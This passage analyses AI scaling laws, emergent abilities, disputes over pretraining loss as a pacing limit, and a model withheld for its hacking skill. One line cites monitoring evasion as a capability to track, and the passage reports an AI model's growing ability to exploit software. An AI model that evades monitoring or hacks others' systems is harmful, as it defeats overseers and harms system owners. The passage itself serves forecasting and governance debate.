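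The same is true of their experiment on toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. They gave models of different sizes 1,000 prompts, half of them toxic, and scored 25 replies to each prompt with an automatic detector. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size. They did not know whether people would notice a difference that size, and such detectors have biases. Still, the result was a useful warning that a model's behavior can get worse as its loss falls and its skills improve.

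### Why companies build the models anyway

Ganguli and colleagues also used this mix of predictability and unpredictability to explain why companies would keep building larger models. A company can use a scaling law to predict the cost of training a model to a given loss. If a valuable skill improves in step with the loss, the company can also estimate the return on its investment, which makes a large training run less like speculative research and more like engineering.

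The estimate can also be a reason not to spend the money. When the team tested language models as movie recommenders, the error fell smoothly as the models grew, but the trend implied that matching the best specialized system would take 800 trillion parameters.

Profit, scientific curiosity and prestige encourage organizations to build and deploy large models, while cost, a shortage of engineers, safety problems and the lack of standards discourage them. The difficulty is that a company can foresee much of the return before training a model but may discover the harms only after releasing it. "Predictability and Surprise" correctly predicted that more organizations would build ever-larger models and would have strong motives to deploy them despite the possible harm, and Anthropic became one of those organizations.

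"Predictability and Surprise" proposed subsidized computing for academics, more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), new forms of oversight and auditing, better evaluation tools, and a systematic study of abrupt jumps in ability. The researchers' impression, based only on their experience, was that jumps affected a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They asked whether any leading indicator could warn of one.

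### Jumps in ability or jumps in the score?

Four months later, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of cases.

One instructive example is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters and several times the compute, which did better than chance. This supports Amodei's belief that scale often removes what looks like a fundamental limit. But the improvement was hard to forecast, because the trend on this test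 had been flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed to find in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. Neither rule gives any credit for getting closer to the right answer. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model's top choice to be the correct option.

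For exact matches the arithmetic is simple. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they are not, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reproduces the shape of the published curves. With five tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
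|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from the first row to the last seems to go from useless to competent, with most of the change in the score coming in the middle. The same formula makes the GPT-3 example less dramatic. If a sum has three independent digits, 8% accuracy means the model got each digit right about 43% of the time, and 80% means about 93%. Accuracy per digit more than doubled, which is still a big improvement for a 13-fold increase in size but much less than the tenfold rise in accuracy on whole sums.

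Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored GPT-3's answers to four-digit additions by counting wrong tokens, and the jump turned into a smooth curve. When they generated more test questions, they found that the small models did get a few right. But OpenAI gave the public access to only four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the smooth curve has no data in the range where the jump appeared.

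Amodei accepted much of this in 2023. Right after the weather comparison, he told Patel that a model's chance of answering a sum correctly may rise suddenly, but that the probability it gives to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 long before that. He said some continuous process underlies many of these cases, though he did not understand it.

Wei and colleagues had made a similar concession in their original paper. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even in models that scored no better than chance. They pointed out, fairly, that this did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply. The harsh scoring rule is often the one that matters in practice, because a person who needs the right sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct.

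The exponent also turns a small error in predicted per-token accuracy into a large error in predicted success on long answers. On a 100-token answer, a model with 99% accuracy per token succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 99.5% succeeds 61% of the time.

Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared the models' test scores with their loss instead of their size. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart and a set of math word problems in both languages), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

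For the two exams, the team then replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which has no all-or-nothing step, and the turning point remained. The evidence from a third measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), is slightly less clear. This score had already begun to improve above the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that such a gain need not mean that the model is better at the task.

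*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, takes a middle position that seems right. The choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during training.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. This helps with forecasting, because scaling laws predict loss. Once a laboratory knows that a task becomes possible at a loss of 2.2, it can work out how much compute it needs to reach that loss. But it learns the threshold from a model that has already crossed it, so the method can't predict when a task will become possible if every existing model still scores no better than chance on it.

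The link between loss and scores also depends on the pretraining data, which laboratories change often. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the link holds across changes in scale, architecture and even the way the text is split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them, or 39%. Of the other 28, some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, and some were too noisy to show a trend, so not all of them were cases of sudden jumps.

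Even when a task scaled regularly in one project, it did not always do so in another. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean scaling law in one research project but went up and down in another that used some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues relied on only two projects, one of which tested models only up to 1 billion parameters, and they expect that better methods may help. Still, 39% is low for a premise on which Amodei's forecast depends. His best defense is that he forecasts broad ability, and an average over many tasks can rise steadily even if scores on most of them do not.

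Some of the irregularity may be luck. When researchers train the same model several times, they start each run from different random numbers, set by a seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size fall into separate clusters depending on the seed, with some solving a task and others failing it. For addition, the clusters remained under a continuous measure of performance.

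*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens it must attend to for the task. The experiments used ten random seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If the largest models behave the same way, the weather comparison is better than it first appeared. Scale would change the odds that a model gains an ability, and a laboratory that can afford only one run at the largest size would see only one of the possible outcomes.

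One response is to forecast something more modest. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper limit of what models can reach after further training, rather than any particular model's score. That limit may be more useful for safety because it concerns what a model could do at its best.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most direct answer to the 2022 question about leading indicators. It studied induction, a model's ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component, a "previous-token head", which reads the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each developed this component. The models later acquired induction in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation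 of 0.977. The component typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the run.

Howe then tried to break the method with an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. The method gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not acquire induction. A stricter signal that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This is strong evidence that the cause of an abrupt ability can be visible before the ability appears. But the models were small, and Howe knew which ability to expect and which component it needed. Ganguli and colleagues worried most about harmful abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and those have no known component to watch.

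## Whether falling loss predicts what a model can do

The leading laboratories almost never publish the loss of their best models, so outsiders had little chance to compare loss with what those models could do. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve.

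### Pachocki's scale

OpenAI measured each model after pretraining but before any RL, using code from its own codebase that it had excluded from the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and later models have gone below 0.8. These losses are far below the minimum of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for their text, presumably because code is much more predictable than prose.

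Pachocki tied abilities to these levels. Fluent conversation emerged at GPT-3.5's loss, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports. Expert-level cybersecurity came later, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

He matched the abilities to the losses after OpenAI had built the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where," in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A developer can plan for a loss of 0.76 but has to build the model to learn that it can prove theorems. Ganguli and colleagues described this gap in 2022. Pachocki's own forecast will be hard to score, because "transformative"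 could describe almost any new ability.

In September, Amodei had called for a slowdown without saying how to measure the pace. In the essay, Pachocki also proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

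### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as a limit, mainly because it does not measure what a model learns in RL.

His evidence compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both combine many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that a model solves a problem is

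P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the problem's difficulty and a sets how sharply the odds change. Because models and benchmarks share a scale, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures. The last column adds the scores that the research group Epoch AI gives the same models in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

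| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The two indexes agree to within about two points, so Kaplan's argument does not depend on Anthropic's scoring. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The loss fell by only 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL.

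The table also gives some support to the claim that lower loss brings broader ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Neither model had the large-scale RL that turned OpenAI's later models into reasoning models. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have improved other things in the nine months between them, but it is the fairer test because it comes closer to holding RL constant.

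The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can change the loss without changing the model much, by setting up training or formatting the test differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. If 1% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion, each has a loss of 20.7 nats, which adds about 0.2 to the average. That is more than the fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, but the model that avoids Z would still be useful for most work.

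The third drawback is that a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. He describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. He would rather track several things together, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, presents this as a verdict that OpenAI's limit would not work, but Kaplan says only that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks. Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not capture advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other proposals.

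In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that about half of the best open models' progress did not require lower loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's loss and release date, and the fit was close (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year.

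If the same held for the closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, because laboratories under a limit would work harder on everything else. His release date is also a proxy for every improvement outside pretraining loss, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of RL. But it is the best available estimate of how much loss explains, and it leaves Amodei's third premise, that lower loss with more RL on top brings broader ability, reasonably plausible.

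### Why the two scales differ

Nobody can rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's by loss. Each laboratory tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict.

Losses per token are also hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 nats per token, or 270 nats in total. A second tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same file into 270 tokens, so a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes this difference, but not the difference in test material. Until the laboratories agree on a common test, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

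The same problem may affect comparisons within OpenAI's series. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the published losses don't correct for this. If they don't, the graph understates the improvement between those two models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph may be an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Newer models may also train on more code and so do better on this test. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because he got nearly the same answer with web text as with code.

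### Loss against compute and loss against time

The OpenAI graph plots loss against release date instead of compute, so it cannot be used to test a scaling law. Loss can stay flat for years because the law has failed, or because the developer has not trained a substantially bigger or better-designed model. It can also drop sharply while still following the law if a developer suddenly uses much more compute.

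On the graph, loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

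Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as evidence that pretraining still works. That is clearly right for 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining nearly plateaued between 2023 and late 2025, with the exception of GPT-4.5, as some people suspected at the time.

The 2020 law's exponent of 0.05 gives a rough size for the change, though the exponent for code may differ. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 in a year corresponds to about 1.6 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 to about 45 times. OpenAI is very unlikely to have expanded its computing capacity that fast, so better methods, better data or previously unused capacity must have contributed.

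The LessWrong user gw offers an explanation along these lines in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then trained a few progressively larger models on computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough time for this, since the largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but criticizes METR for leaving the explanation out.

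I find no better explanation in the public evidence than a backlog of this kind. If that is the cause, the steep fall cannot continue at the same rate once the backlog is gone.

 Pachocki expects something closer to the opposite. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

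OpenAI's loss did not predict the timing of its capability gains. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the loss barely moved, but OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 152. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, during this flat period. When the loss fell sharply in 2026, METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index.

METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5, in a note that the group describes as less reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in loss in some years and mainly in their use of output tokens in others. If so, the index has been steady partly by coincidence, and a lab that improved quickly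 in both at once would break the trend.

### How much compute the Claude models used

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, has reportedly said that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10²³, so these models used at most 170 times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1.80 for a model with that much compute, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. On Epoch AI's index, Chinchilla scores 111 and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scores 150.

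If most current models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, developers have not yet seen the gains that the scaling laws predict at 10²⁷ or 10²⁸, which favors Amodei's forecast. But it would also mean that the trend in AECI scores over time reflects much more than compute, so a forecaster cannot use that trend to estimate how many points ten times the compute would add.

It is harder to reconcile with the claim that clever methods matter little. Much of the gap between Chinchilla and the latest Claude models must come from better data, RL, architecture and training technique. Amodei can answer that his list of seven factors includes data quality and a scalable objective. But that answer doesn't cover architecture and technique, and if gw is right about OpenAI, two years of research on them made a visible difference to the loss itself.

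### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of surprise

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model's ability to hack computer systems had improved sharply. The model is a good test of the 2022 thesis because both its average performance and its hacking ability can be compared with earlier trends.

Mythos Preview reportedly scored about 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on AECI, while Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it. Epoch AI's frontier trend rises 16.6 points a year, so 5.8 points equals about four months of progress. Epoch AI also estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

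The model's hacking ability was therefore further ahead than the average, as Ganguli and colleagues would have expected, but not by much. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This resembles the 2022 paper's recidivism experiment, but it does not show that the skill appeared abruptly, since earlier models could already find and exploit some flaws. A lead of seven months is a jump along an existing trend.

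A trend over time is also an imperfect standard of surprise here. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, and a developer that trains an unusually large model should expect it to score above the trend. Someone who knew how much compute went into Mythos might have found its average score less surprising. Knowing the compute would have helped much less in predicting whether the model could break into other people's software, which determined how Anthropic released it.

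### Why Anthropic's progress sped up

The higher scores after Mythos fit a broader acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

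In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation, that the second break may be the same effect of large-scale RL, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Each laboratory sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

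One of Kaplan's comparisons is evidence against the simplest version of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored seven points above its predecessor at nearly the same loss, so Anthropic was already getting substantial gains outside pretraining months before the break. nostalgebraist can reply that these gains came from RL on a smaller scale.

The timing also fits poorly with METR's explanation. AI assistance cannot have doubled the pace in late 2025 unless Amodei's February estimate of a 15–20% speed-up from coding models was far too low. AI assistance could have become important later in 2026, after RL had started the acceleration.

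The size of the acceleration also depends on how one treats Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no acceleration, but this version includes both. There are too few models to determine from the scores alone how much of each there was.

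A mixed explanation seems most likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has already sped up the research considerably, but also thinks that RL made progress easier for a given amount of effort. The relative size of the two effects matters for forecasts. A late gain from RL would make Anthropic's progress faster until it eventually slowed as RL approached its ceiling, whereas AI that improves its own successors could speed up progress again. Davidson considers the second outcome more likely than he did before METR's report, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent it.
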